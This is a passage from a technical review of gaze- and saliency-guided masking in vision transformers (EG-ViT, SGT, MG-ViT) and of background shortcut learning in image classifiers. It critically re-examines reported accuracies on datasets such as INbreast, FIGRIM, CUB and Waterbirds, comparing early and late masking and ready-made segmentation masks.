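| CAT2000 | Large | 87.87% → 89.27% | 31.47% → 16.80% |

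The PSL fell in all twelve comparisons, while accuracy rose in nine. The PSL fell most for the large model on INbreast, from 43.9% to 19.0%, but that model classified only two more images correctly, up from 75 to 77 out of 83.

The INbreast figures have two further problems. First, Ma and colleagues define the PSL over the test set, but most of these values fit a count over all 410 mammograms (for example, 180 of 410 is 43.90%). Most of the maps would then show training images, as they did for EG-ViT. Second, most of the mammograms are normal, so they have no correct spot to highlight. A judge can still object to a map that highlights the nipple, which has no disease in any of these images, or the black area outside the breast. But for most of the dataset, a "relevant" region can hardly mean more than breast tissue. SIIM-ACR has the same problem, since most of its X-rays are negative.

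The SIIM-ACR results are better than EG-ViT's in one respect, because AUC rose at all three model sizes, from 77.5% to 85.5% for the small, from 81.5% to 85.5% for the base and from 84.2% to 86.6% for the large. This suggests SGT did get better at distinguishing positive from negative X-rays. Part of the small model's gain may come from a weak baseline, since the plain vision transformer that Wu and colleagues later listed came close to SGT's AUC. As with EG-ViT, there are no separate results for patients with and without a chest drain.

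### Comparing sources for the mask

Any mask that hides patches during training might help a little because it makes the images more varied. Ma and colleagues trained the small model with masks from several sources to find out whether the choice of patches matters. The reported accuracies are consistent with test sets of 83 images for INbreast and 636 for FIGRIM, so the table gives the number of correct answers.

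| Mask source | INbreast, correct of 83 | INbreast, PSL | FIGRIM, correct of 636 | FIGRIM, PSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 76 | 50.00% | 605 | 43.40% |
| Recorded gaze | 78 | 37.50% | 608 | 39.31% |
| Random positions | 75 | 54.10% | 593 | 42.45% |
| Grad-CAM | 76 | 56.80% | 598 | 39.78% |
| Salient-object detection | 76 | 47.56% | 596 | 36.95% |
| Predicted saliency, 49 patches | 78 | 38.29% | 601 | 35.85% |
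| Predicted saliency, 64 patches | 78 | 43.41% | 603 | 35.06% |
| Predicted saliency, 81 patches | 76 | 55.85% | 602 | 29.87% |

The random mask is the control, so any advantage over it should come from the choice of patches. When the mask keeps 49 or 64 patches, predicted saliency beats the random mask by three images on INbreast and eight to ten on FIGRIM. Its PSL is also lower. These differences all favour predicted saliency, but some may be due to chance because the training runs were not repeated.

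On INbreast, the mask made from the network's own Grad-CAM maps led to the highest PSL. This is to be expected if the network already relied on the wrong regions, because the mask would keep those regions and hide the others.

Ma and colleagues used a model called VST for salient-object detection, which is meant to outline the most noticeable object in a picture. All values inside the outline are the same, so they can't be used to rank the patches there. EML-NET's maps are graded, which makes it easy to keep exactly 49 or 64 patches. On INbreast, the two sources differed by only two images, though the PSL was nine points lower with EML-NET's 49-patch mask.

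The best mask size also differed between datasets. Ma and colleagues suggest that small masks suit medical images because lesions are small, while objects in photographs need larger masks. Their main results for the small model use 49 patches on INbreast and 64 on FIGRIM. They describe no validation set, as with EG-ViT, so they may have chosen these sizes and the threshold of 0.5 using test results.

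### Tasks in which the background belongs to the answer

FIGRIM differs from the bird and X-ray datasets because its labels name whole scenes. Bylinskii, Isola and colleagues (2015) collected it for *Intrinsic and extrinsic effects on image memorability*, a study of which pictures people remember. Its 21 categories include pasture, mountain and airport terminal (Bylinskii, 2015, slides). Grass may be irrelevant to whether a building is a house, but it is much of what makes a place a pasture. The idea of a background shortcut is hard to apply here because a pasture has no single object to separate from the background.

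It is also hard to say what an irrelevant region would be in many CAT2000 images. For *CAT2000*, Borji and Itti (2015) recorded the eye movements of 120 people who freely viewed 4,000 images in 20 categories. Ma and colleagues left out five categories, such as "Noisy" and "Jumbled", but kept others that describe a kind of picture, including cartoons, art and line drawings. In a line drawing, for example, every stroke is evidence of the category. SGT's accuracy gains were nevertheless most consistent on this dataset, at 16 to 21 of about 1,500 test images for each model size.

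Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, can depend heavily on an object's surroundings to label a scene. In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) asked two such models to choose among eight scene categories, such as kitchen or coast. The models were right 96% and 97% of the time with the whole photograph, but only 59% and 53% of the time when a single object was visible on a grey background. They often chose the wrong scene, but one in which the object could plausibly occur. This mask is much harsher than SGT's, which keeps at least a quarter of the patches. When the models had to name the object instead, the same grey background raised one model's accuracy from 62% to 71% and lowered the other's from 91% to 76%.

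The surroundings can be legitimate evidence even when a label names an object. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, compared classifiers trained on crops around the object with classifiers trained on whole images. On Spawrious, a synthetic set of dog breeds whose backgrounds change between training and testing, cropping raised accuracy from 37.9% to 94.3%. On a dataset of fungi, it lowered accuracy, averaged over the species, from 47.6% to 45.0%. Janouskova and colleagues think this may be because many fungi grow only in certain environments, but they also note that their crops were less precise on this dataset. Choosing between the two classifiers by their confidence gave 48.2% on the fungi and 83.0% on the dogs, where the context was misleading and cropping alone scored 11 points higher.

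Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026), in *How Far Is Too Far?*, measured both effects on ImageNet classes. Moving objects from their natural surroundings onto neutral backgrounds lowered accuracy by about 12 to 16 percentage points. With the object removed, the networks still averaged 13.3% accuracy from the background alone, compared with 0.1% for random guessing among 1,000 classes. Unusual surroundings also misled these networks, whose accuracy was 9 to 19 points lower when objects were pasted onto the least related backgrounds than when they were pasted onto the most closely related ones.

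Human gaze is also a doubtful guide to scenes because people can recognise a place largely from parts of the picture they are not looking at. In *Peripheral overconfidence in a scene categorization task* (Sharvashidze, Toscani and Valsecchi, 2025), people saw photographs of beaches, deserts, forests and mountains for a twentieth of a second, with either the centre or the edges hidden. Accuracy improved as more of the periphery became visible. An earlier experiment, summarised in *Focal and Ambient Processing of Built Environments*, found that people were no worse at recognising a scene when the area within 5 degrees of their point of gaze was hidden, but considerably worse when they saw only that area. A mask made from people's fixations may therefore discard parts of the picture they use to recognise the scene.

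### Did SGT lose accuracy because it lost shortcuts?

On FIGRIM, the small SGT model had a lower PSL than the plain transformer but also slightly lower accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy to the mask, which removed shortcuts that had helped the plain transformer. Some categories, such as castles, towers and skyscrapers, can look alike, so a network may find it easier to distinguish them by grass, clouds or the position of the sky.

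The drop in accuracy being explained is tiny, from 95.13% to 94.81%, or two images out of 636. The large model classified three fewer images correctly, and the base model classified two more.

The other results do not fit the explanation well either. If removing shortcuts reduced accuracy, a lower PSL should generally come with fewer correct answers. But the base model's PSL fell by 3.6 points while its accuracy rose, and masks from recorded gaze lowered the small model's PSL by 4.1 points and added three correct answers. The random mask barely changed the PSL but reduced the number of correct answers by 12, more than any other mask. Losing useful patches can evidently lower accuracy without making the heat maps look better.

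A comparison between architectures gives the explanation some support. ResNet-101 had a PSL of only 11.8% on FIGRIM and an accuracy of 90.1%, five points below the small transformer's. But the two networks differ in many ways besides their use of the background. The transformer's advantage could also come from combining evidence from the whole scene, which would be legitimate here even if a judge counted some of its heat maps as shortcuts.

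Ma and colleagues also blame the gaze data, arguing that radiologists look at X-rays with a purpose, whereas ordinary viewers of photographs look around aimlessly and are drawn to people. However, FIGRIM's viewers did have a task, because their eye movements were recorded in a memory experiment in which they had to recognise repeated pictures (*Proto-Object Based Saliency Model With Texture Detection Channel*). Only 158 of the 630 main scenes contain a person or a face, even counting animals and objects with face-like features (*Overt attentional correlates of memorability of scene images*, 2020). Ma and colleagues used the 630 main scenes for testing and trained on the rest of the collection, where the share may differ. If it is similar, a bias towards people could misplace the masks in only about a quarter of the training images. Accuracy was also highest with the mask made from FIGRIM's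 recorded gaze, so aimless gaze is an unlikely reason for SGT's lower accuracy.

Finding out whether the sky behind a castle is a shortcut would require testing the network on castles photographed elsewhere. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports such a test with radar images of vehicles, in which the background was clearly a shortcut. With the vehicle removed, a network still identified it from the background 75.6% of the time in the scenes used for training, but only 6.9% of the time in new scenes. On complete images from new scenes, the network was right 22.8% of the time, and removing the background raised this to 30.8%. For FIGRIM, Ma and colleagues had only test images from the same collection as the training images.

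## The added residual path from the input to the last layer

EG-ViT and SGT both return the masked patches to the network just before its last layer. *Mask-guided Vision Transformer (MG-ViT) for Few-Shot Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) does the same in MG-ViT, a model built for tasks with very few labelled images. The three papers share several authors and give nearly the same reasons for the component.

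### The equation and its variants

The small transformer in these experiments has 12 layers. The first 11 process the masked image. The model then adds the original embedding of every patch to the token at the same position, and the 12th layer processes the result. Write z₀ with superscript i for the original embedding of patch i, and z̃ for the token at its position after L − 1 layers, where L = 12. The input to the last layer is then

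$$\hat{z}_{L-1}^{\,i}=\begin{cases}\tilde{z}_{L-1}^{\,i}+z_0^{\,i} & \text{for a kept patch}\\[2pt] z_0^{\,i} & \text{for a masked patch}\end{cases}$$

The class token goes from layer 11 to layer 12 without any addition. The path has no weights of its own.

EG-ViT and MG-ViT use this form, whereas SGT's equation is a plain sum over all patches. The two forms agree if the model deletes the masked tokens, because no masked tokens remain to add the embedding to. If the model only zeroes them, they pick up content from the kept patches over 11 layers, which EG-ViT and MG-ViT's form discards and SGT's keeps. SGT's equation also passes the class token to the last layer in its initial state, which would discard everything the token had accumulated in earlier layers. This is almost certainly a notation error.

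Ma and colleagues explain that masking in the first layer risks losing useful background information and the positional relationships among the patches. Chen and colleagues likewise want to restore global information, "especially the position information". Both groups cite masked autoencoders as an inspiration. This pre-training method hides most of an image's patches and trains a network to reconstruct them. Unlike the added path, it never gives the network the hidden content as input.

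The argument about position is hard to follow. In MG-ViT and SGT, every kept patch receives its position embedding before the first layer, and the ordinary residual connections carry it onwards. Only masked patches can lose their positions, which happens in MG-ViT because the mask also multiplies the position embeddings, but not in SGT, which adds them after masking. Ma and colleagues define EG-ViT's patch embeddings first with positions and then without. The second definition would leave the model with no position embeddings, so EG-ViT probably masks the patch and position embeddings together, as MG-ViT does.

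None of the papers makes clear whether the embedding added back at the last layer includes the patch's position. If it does not, a masked patch in MG-ViT returns with no record of where it was, and the path fails at one of its two stated purposes. The path still brings back the background's content, which may help or harm the model.

### What a masked patch can still do

Suppose a photograph shows a bird on a lake, and the mask keeps 49 patches around the bird and removes 147, mostly water. In the first 11 layers, the removed patches have no effect on the kept tokens. Before the 12th layer, each removed patch returns as its raw embedding. The last layer computes a key and a value from this embedding, and the class token attends to it along with the kept patches. The final linear layer predicts the class from the class token. Replacing the lake with a forest would change the value vectors,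 and so the class token and possibly the predicted class.

The size of the effect depends on the attention scores. If all 197 tokens score equally, the 147 returned patches receive 75% of the class token's attention. This share falls to 28% if each of the other 50 tokens scores 2 points higher, and to 5% if each scores 4 points higher. A trained model could therefore give very little attention to the returned patches or depend on them heavily. Attending to water lowers the loss where water predicts the label in the training images.

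The returned patches can contribute only limited information because they pass through just one attention operation before the prediction. They cannot exchange information with one another before passing it to the class token. The class token receives a weighted sum of their vectors, each computed from a single 16 by 16 pixel patch. This sum can convey colour, brightness and fine texture, but hardly the outline of a boat that spans several patches.

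Colour and texture may well be enough to distinguish water from forest, though the evidence is indirect. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) removed all attention blocks from a very small vision transformer, so that it processed each patch alone and averaged the results. Trained on 100 ImageNet classes, this network reached 69.2% accuracy, against 78.2% for the complete network. Its patches went through all the remaining layers before the averaging, which is much more processing than a returned patch gets, but telling water from land is also a far easier task than telling 100 classes apart.

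Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, trained parts of the same network on data with and without a shortcut and measured how much each part contributed to the errors. Their tests included a small DeiT transformer and Waterbirds. The shallow layers contributed mostly by encoding the misleading features, and the deep layers mostly by losing the useful ones. But no single block accounted for the whole shortcut, and the pattern varied considerably between datasets and architectures. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) altered the backgrounds of Waterbirds images, for instance by removing colour, blurring or adding noise. Vision models, including some pre-trained on ImageNet, were sensitive to these changes, which suggests that simple properties of a background affect how readily a network uses it.

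At test time, the path would matter most in a model that still masks its input, because background information could reach the last layer only through it. None of the three designs seems to work that way. SGT uses no mask at test time, EG-ViT probably doesn't either, and MG-ViT never masks images of the classes it has to recognise. The background of a test image therefore enters at the first layer anyway. In these models the path matters mainly during training. Masking a training image is supposed to make the network find the label without the background, but the path lets the last layer use the background anyway.

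### MG-ViT and learning from a few images

In few-shot learning, a model has many labelled images of some classes (the base dataset) but only a few images of the classes it must learn (the novel dataset). Chen and colleagues first train a plain transformer on the base dataset, then fine-tune it on the novel images and the base images that most resemble them. They find these base images by training a model on the novel images and selecting the base images on which its loss is lowest.

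Chen and colleagues mask only the base images, because they wanted to use everything in the few novel images and expected importance maps learned from so few examples to be noisy. For each base image, they compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each patch embedding and keep the 49 patches with the largest gradients. Like the Grad-CAM masks tested with SGT, this mask may preserve background that the network already depends on.

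The added path also changes what the pre-trained last layer receives. To let the network adjust, Chen and colleagues begin fine-tuning with a few epochs on unmasked base images.

The classification task uses 17 kinds of fruit and weed as base classes and four kinds of vegetable as novel classes. The middle row of the table shows the model without the mask, but with similar base images and with novel images that a clustering method picked as representative.

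| Training method | 1 image per class | 5 images | 10 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 74.9% | 90.2% | 94.6% |
| Selected images, no mask | 82.1% | 97.8% | 97.9% |
| Selected images and mask (MG-ViT) | 85.6% | 98.1% | 98.5% |

With one image per class, MG-ViT was 10.7 points more accurate than plain fine-tuning, but the mask accounts for only 3.5 of those points. The mask adds 0.3 points with five images per class and 0.6 with ten. Most of the improvement seems to come from the choice of training images.

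The second task was to find apples in orchard photographs. MG-ViT raised average precision, a measure of detection quality, from 47.9% to 50.6% with five labelled images, from 56.2% to 65.3% with ten and from 74.9% to 76.0% with thirty. The mask accounted for 2.0, 1.2 and 0.7 points of these gains. A mask in one continuous block worked better than scattered patches for detection (65.3% against 63.1% with ten images), but scattered patches were slightly better for classification.

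Chen and colleagues did not test a version of MG-ViT without the added path. They also do not say whether the model without the mask had the path, so some of the mask's apparent contribution could come from the path. Neither task used images with changed backgrounds. The journal version, *Mask-Guided Vision Transformer for Few-Shot Learning* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), keeps the path and adds a segmentation task and a comparison with ResNets.

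### Accuracy with and without the path

The SGT paper is the only one of the three original papers that compares models with and without the path. Ma and colleagues also varied the layer where they applied the mask. The numbers in brackets are correct answers out of 83.

| Mask applied at layer | INbreast, with path | INbreast, without | FIGRIM, with path | FIGRIM, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
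| 1 | 93.98% (78) | 90.36% (75) | 94.81% | 94.27% |
| 3 | 92.77% (77) | 89.17% (74) | 94.65% | 94.65% |
| 5 | 91.57% (76) | 87.95% (73) | 94.77% | 94.77% |
| 7 | 87.95% (73) | 87.95% (73) | 94.28% | 94.81% |
| 9 | 91.57% (76) | 93.98% (78) | 94.03% | 94.13% |

On INbreast, the path helped when the mask was applied early, made no difference at layer 7 and hurt performance at layer 9. A plausible reason is that by layer 7 the kept tokens have already absorbed information from the rest of the image, so the path has less to restore. The trend on FIGRIM is similar, but the differences are all about half a percentage point or less.

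The differences are too small to establish any of this. With the mask at layer 1, the setting Ma and colleagues chose, the model with the path classifies three more of the 83 mammogram crops correctly. Even if the two models disagreed on only those three crops, all three would favour the same model one time in four if the models were equally accurate. The AUC at layer 1 also hardly differs, at 91.55% with the path and 91.47% without. A mask at layer 1 with the path and a mask at layer 9 without it tie for the best INbreast accuracy in the table.

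If the layer 1 result is real, it counts against the idea that masking itself made SGT more accurate. The plain transformer classified 76 crops correctly, masking without the path 75, and masking with the path 78, so accuracy improved only when the path returned the background to the last layer. Ma and colleagues found a lower proportion of shortcut learning for SGT than for the plain transformer, but they give no figure for the version without the path, so the path's own effect on shortcut learning is unknown. The accuracies cannot determine that effect, because the test images came from the same collections as the training images.

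Better evidence that returning discarded patches improves ordinary accuracy exists, but it comes from work on speed. In *SkipViT*, Ataiefard, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on ImageNet that drop the patches receiving the least attention from the class token. When the network dropped 45% of the patches at layer 6 and replaced them with a single averaged token, its accuracy was 68.39%. When the dropped patches instead skipped the layers in between and rejoined the others at layer 11, accuracy was 70.64%, slightly above the complete network's 70.17%. The test set had 50,000 images, so the 2.25-point gap is far too large to come from the choice of test images, although a single training run can still do well by chance.

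Unlike the added path, SkipViT sends patches through several ordinary layers before they leave, so they return with context from the rest of the image rather than as raw embeddings. Ataiefard and colleagues argue that an object's surroundings can marginally guide the classification, but they did not test whether this is still true when the surroundings change.

### The missing test with swapped backgrounds

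Testing whether the path reopens a background shortcut would require two models with the same masks and training data, one with the path and one without. Both would need to keep their masks on at test time and classify objects on out-of-distribution backgrounds, for example in ImageNet-9. If the path reopens the shortcut, the model with the path should show a larger background gap. Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Aniraj and colleagues tested a hard-masking transformer without such a path on changed backgrounds, but it differs from the 2022 designs in too many other ways to isolate the path's effect.

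A simpler check, which needs only one trained model, is to swap the pixels of the masked patches while keeping the mask and the visible patches fixed. Without the residual path, a hard mask from the first layer onwards guarantees that the output stays exactly the same, so any change in the output of a model with the path measures the leak.

The closest recent experiment is by Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, who ran a classifier on two versions of an image, such as a Waterbirds picture with its original background and with a replacement. At one layer, they copied the background tokens from the second run into the first and let the network finish. This undid much of the original background's effect on the prediction only if done early enough, before the background's influence had spread to other tokens. Their method includes no added path. In a masked model with one, the same swap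 just before the last layer would capture the background's entire effect, because background content enters only at that layer.

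## Masking the image or masking the features: an experiment on birds

In 2023, Aniraj and colleagues tested classifiers on images with deliberately changed backgrounds, which was not done for any of the models trained with gaze or saliency masks. They compared classifiers that never receive the background with classifiers that process the whole image and discard the background features at the end. They trained all of them on the original CUB photographs, then tested how well they identified the same 200 species on the pasted backgrounds of Waterbirds.

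### Two places for the mask

A classifier has a backbone h, which turns an image into features, and a head g, which turns the features into one score per species. Let x be the image and m a mask with 1 for every bird pixel and 0 for every background pixel. Early masking multiplies the image by the mask before the backbone processes it:

$$y=g\big(h(x\odot m)\big)$$

Late masking gives the backbone the whole image and multiplies its output instead:

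$$y=g\big(h(x)\odot m'\big)$$

Here y is the list of scores, and m′ is the mask shrunk to the feature grid, so it has one value per patch in a vision transformer. Both masks are hard, and neither version has an added residual path.

In this experiment, early masking paints the background black. The edge of the black area still shows the bird's silhouette, but background content remains only where the mask is wrong.

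The masks came from Mask2Former, a segmentation network that Aniraj and colleagues fine-tuned on hand-drawn outlines for the CUB training photographs. They measured a Dice score (twice the overlap between the predicted and true bird areas, divided by the sum of the two areas) of 96.1% on the CUB test photographs and 91.8% on Waterbirds.

The transformers started from DINOv2 weights and received 518 by 518 pixel images. Aniraj and colleagues also tested ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, starting from ImageNet weights and using 224 by 224 pixel images. Differences between the two therefore cannot be attributed to architecture alone.

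### Masking in training, in testing, or both

In the first experiment, the backbone was frozen and only the final layer was trained, for 90 epochs. The transformer's final layer received the class token and the average of the patch tokens. The table shows the accuracy of the base-sized models.

| Training images | Test images | ViT-B, CUB | ViT-B, new backgrounds | ConvNeXt-B, CUB | ConvNeXt-B, new backgrounds |
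|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 89.20% | 76.65% | 88.00% | 65.96% |
| Whole | Masked | 87.69% | 83.00% | 77.52% | 68.51% |
| Masked | Whole | 88.35% | 82.15% | 84.36% | 67.21% |
| Masked | Masked | 90.10% | 86.93% | 85.69% | 80.10% |

Without any mask, the transformer's accuracy was 12.6 percentage points lower on the new backgrounds. Masking only the test images recovered about half of this loss by removing the misleading backgrounds. Masking only the training images helped almost as much, even though the backgrounds were visible at test time, because the final layer had never received background features in training and so could not learn to rely on them. With masks in both stages, the difference between old and new backgrounds shrank to 3.2 points. The masks were less accurate on Waterbirds, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

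On the original photographs, masking only the test images lowered the transformer's accuracy by 1.5 points and ConvNeXt's by 10.5. Some of ConvNeXt's drop may be due to the large black areas, which it had not been trained on, rather than to reliance on habitat. Wang and Lu avoid this problem by pasting in a background of the opposite kind. When both training and test images were masked, ConvNeXt was still 2.3 points worse on CUB. But when the whole network was fine-tuned, the masked version was slightly ahead (90.31% against 89.62%), so much of the 2.3-point loss probably occurred because the frozen layers had not been trained on black areas.

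Larger transformers were more accurate on new backgrounds and gained less from the mask. With masks in both stages, the small model's accuracy rose from 71.15% to 84.05%, and the large model's rose from 80.76% to 88.30%.

### Why fine-tuning hurt the unmasked transformer

Aniraj and colleagues then trained all the layers, for 300 epochs. The masked models had their masks on in both training and testing. These are the accuracies on new backgrounds:

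| Masking | ViT-B, frozen | ViT-B, fine-tuned | ConvNeXt-B, frozen | ConvNeXt-B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.65% | 68.36% | 65.96% | 76.20% |
| Late | 76.55% | 74.76% | 77.95% | 78.42% |
| Early | 86.93% | 88.81% | 80.10% | 87.01% |

Fine-tuning lowered the unmasked transformer's accuracy by 8.3 points. Its accuracy on the original CUB test set rose slightly, from 89.20% to 89.38%, so that test did not reveal the drop.

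With a frozen backbone, training can only change how the final layer combines DINOv2's features. Fine-tuning can change every layer to better predict the species in 5,994 photographs, about 30 per species. If most photographs of a species show open sea, detecting open sea lowers the training loss, just as detecting the shape of the beak does. Early masking prevents the model from using the sea, and with it the same fine-tuning improved accuracy on new backgrounds by 1.9 points.

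This explanation, essentially the one Aniraj and colleagues give, fits the transformer better than ConvNeXt. The unmasked ConvNeXt gained 10 points from fine-tuning, perhaps because its ImageNet features left more room for improvement on birds.

Unlike the frozen models, the fine-tuned ones also trained with Mixup, which blends two training pictures, and CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one picture into another. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, combined these two with random colour changes to train a ResNet-50 on two-class Waterbirds images without any unusual pairings of bird and background. Worst-group accuracy fell from 33.4% to 15.9%, and they suspect that such augmentation strengthens the preference for backgrounds. The same effect could explain part of the transformer's drop in accuracy.

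Late masking was 6.4 points better than no mask for the fine-tuned transformer, but 14 points worse than early masking. Late masking discards the features at background positions, but by the last layer the features at the bird's positions also contain background content.

Aniraj and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on the two-class version of Waterbirds, using the true outlines as masks. Worst-group accuracy was 97.2% with early masking and 84.0% with late masking. Even with these better outlines, late masking did worse than a fine-tuned DINOv2 model with no mask (95.8%).

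### Depth of the mask and choice of tokens

If background content spreads as the image passes through the network, masking earlier should work better. Aniraj and colleagues tested this in ConvNeXt, again with fine-tuning. On new backgrounds, ConvNeXt-B reached 78.42% with the mask after the last stage, 80.04% with it one stage earlier and 87.01% with it on the image. The order was the same for the small and large versions, although the two late positions differed by only 0.3 points in the large one.

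The big improvement comes when the mask moves from the second-to-last stage to the image itself, and the researchers tested no position in between. A mask after the first stage might do nearly as well as one on the image, or hardly better than a late one. They could not find settings that kept the transformer's training stable when the mask came before the last stage, so this series covers only a convolutional network.

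They did vary what the transformer's final layer receives. The table again gives accuracies on new backgrounds after fine-tuning.

| Input to the final layer | No mask | Late masking | Early masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class token | 71.35% | 80.54% | 88.60% |
| Averaged patch tokens | 67.74% | 84.50% | 89.22% |
| Both | 68.36% | 74.76% | 88.81% |

The study's best accuracy, 89.22%, came from early masking with averaged patch tokens. This setup classified only about 36 more of the 5,794 test images correctly than the class token did, and Aniraj and colleagues report no repeated runs, so the choice between them hardly matters once the background is removed from the image. Averaged patch tokens do need fine-tuning, since they reached only 24.71% with a frozen backbone and no mask.

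With late masking, it matters a great deal which tokens the classifier reads. The class token has no position in the image, so a mask over positions cannot remove the background information it has gathered. A classifier that reads only the patch tokens avoids this problem and scores 84.50%, less than five points below early masking. The 2025 paper concludes that late-masking models level off around 76% on this test, but the late-masking baseline it takes from the earlier study is the weaker version, which uses both kinds of token.

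Some of the late-masking results are odd, however. The version with both inputs did worse than either input alone. With a frozen backbone, the classifier that uses only the class token scored 75.10% with a late mask and 80.35% without it, although according to the equation the mask should make no difference. The two models must have differed in some way that the equation does not include, so the exact size of the gap between early and late masking is uncertain.

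### From bird outlines to ready-made masks

The experiment uses only one collection of birds, and the new backgrounds are pasted in. A bird photographed at noon and pasted into a dark forest has the wrong lighting and a visible edge. These flaws affect every model in the comparison, but not necessarily equally. The masks are the greater practical obstacle, because the segmentation network was trained on human-drawn outlines of the same species it later had to find, and few datasets have such outlines. Aniraj and colleagues acknowledge this and also point to the extra computation needed to run a second network on every image.

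General-purpose segmentation models could remove the need to outline objects by hand. The best known is Segment Anything (SAM), which outlines whatever object a point or a box indicates. In *What Happens Without Background?*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2024) used a separate detector to supply the boxes and SAM to cut out the birds in CUB, as well as cars and aircraft in two similar collections. They corrected by hand the masks that were wrong, about 1 to 2% of the total.

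They then fine-tuned four networks and tried the same four combinations of whole and masked images. A base-sized transformer classified 90.3% of the CUB birds correctly without masks, 84.0% with only the test images masked, 88.5% with only the training images masked and 91.3% with both masked. Masking both sets of images raised the accuracy of all four networks on all three collections, by 0.5 to 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues take the drop when only the test images were masked as a sign that the networks relied on the background, although the unfamiliar blank areas could explain some of it here too. They did not test on changed backgrounds.

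In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) masked the images they gave to CLIP, a model trained on pictures and their captions. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with the text "A photo of X" for every class X, so it needs no further training. A ready-made segmentation model called HQES split each picture into objects. The researchers then turned everything outside one object grey, cropped the picture around that object and enlarged it before giving it to CLIP.

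HQES produces many masks per picture. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds for different ways of choosing the one to use.

| Choice of mask | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| No mask | 83.6% |
| Object that CLIP classifies most confidently | 78.6% |
| Object on which five CLIP models are least uncertain | 86.8% |
| Object that gives the true label the highest probability | 96.0% |
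| Human outline of the bird | 96.7% |

The segmentation is nearly as good as a human outline. The hard part is finding the right object without knowing the true label, and choosing by CLIP's own confidence was worse than using no mask. On the random-background images of ImageNet-9, even choosing with five models lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 88.6%, whereas choosing with the true label raised it to 95.2%. On ImageNet-D, a collection of generated pictures with objects in unexpected places, masks raised accuracy from 17.6% to 60.4% without the label and to 68.0% with it.

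Rubinstein and colleagues present the label-based choice as a way to measure how much masking could help, not as a usable method. Their procedure also enlarges the object, so some of the improvement may come from that rather than from removing the background.

Similar reservations apply to other measures of mask quality. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) compares the masks supplied with a subset of ImageNet to masks from GroundedSAM, which combines SAM with a detector that accepts text. The average overlap (shared area divided by combined area) was 0.93. But the detector had received the class name, which a classifier is supposed to predict.

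One way to avoid the choice is to keep all the segments and learn a weight for each. *Spatially Grounded Concept-Based Image Classification* (Eisenberg, Rozner and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, built from SAM segments. Its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 72.0%, better than the 65.1% of similar interpretable models but far below the best results with masks. The model learns the weights from the training labels, and its training objective does not penalise weight on the background.

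Ready-made masks also let researchers measure how much of a drop in accuracy comes from the background. CounterAnimals contains photographs of 45 kinds of animal in common surroundings (polar bears on snow) and rarer ones (polar bears on dirt). CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on the photographs with rarer surroundings. When Rubinstein and colleagues turned the backgrounds grey, using the true label to choose the mask, a difference of 8.5 points remained. Much of the original difference therefore seems to arise because the animals themselves are harder to recognise in the photographs with rarer surroundings.

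Roder and Schweighofer use masks only to prepare training data. They argue that classifying from the object alone requires a reliable mask for every new image and adds computation to each prediction. In their setup, the latest version of SAM was about 30 times larger than a specialised detector, and they expect SAM to do worse on industrial or scientific images. They therefore marked the bird patches in 287 Waterbirds images, about 5% of the training set, and trained a small detector on them. They used the detector's masks to cut out all the training birds and paste them onto other training backgrounds. The classifier receives whole images at test time.

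When the training data contained only landbirds on land and waterbirds on water, a ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way reached a worst-group accuracy of 33.4%, and one trained with swapped backgrounds reached 92.2%. Masks that cut off parts of the bird lowered accuracy sharply, but including some background around the bird did little harm.

### The objection that context is useful

All these methods treat the background as a distraction, but it can also be good evidence of what the object is. *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly* (Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas, 2024) gives the example of a partly hidden spectacled bear. The species eats mostly plants, so the vegetation around the bear can help to identify it.

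Training a network to ignore backgrounds can damage its other abilities. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) describes a version of CLIP adapted using images of birds on many different backgrounds. The adapted model got better at classifying birds, but its ability to recognise scenes and other objects collapsed.

Janouskova and colleagues propose classifying the object and the whole image separately, then combining the two predictions. A detector finds the object from a general text prompt such as "dog" or "mushroom". One classifier is trained on crops around the object and another on whole images. Because the crop classifier never receives the full scene, it has little chance to learn a background shortcut.

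They tried several ways of combining the two. On Spawrious, the synthetic dogs with changed test backgrounds, the results differed enormously:

| Prediction | Accuracy on Spawrious |
|---|---|
| Whole image | 43.20% |
| Object only | 91.31% |
| Background only | 2.62% |
| Whichever of object and whole image is more confident | 76.66% |
| Object, unless its confidence is below a threshold | 91.26% |

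Guessing among four breeds would give 25%, so the background pointed to the wrong breed rather than just being uninformative. The whole-image classifier was often confident when it was wrong, so choosing by confidence lowered accuracy by almost 15 points compared with using the object alone. Choosing the combination method on validation images gave an even lower accuracy of 43.00%. Those images had the same backgrounds as the training set, on which the whole-image classifier was right 99.9% of the time, so they gave no reason to prefer the object and no way to learn when to trust the context.

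The evidence that context helps is weaker than it first appears. On FungiTastic, a collection of fungus photographs, the object classifier and the whole-image classifier each scored about 43%, and a weighted combination of the two scored 48.27%. But combining two whole-image classifiers trained from different random starting points gave 48.54%, so the gain is what one would expect from combining any two models.

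Janouskova and colleagues also report that combining predictions doubled the accuracy of BioCLIP, a version of CLIP for biology, on the same fungi. Its accuracy was 18.62% on whole images, 16.87% on objects and 37.80% when the more confident of the two predictions was used. These three figures cannot all have been measured in the same way on the same images. The combined prediction can be right only when at least one of the two is right, which is true for at most 35.49% of images, the sum of the first two figures. In their 2025 paper, they report only a slight improvement for the fungi.

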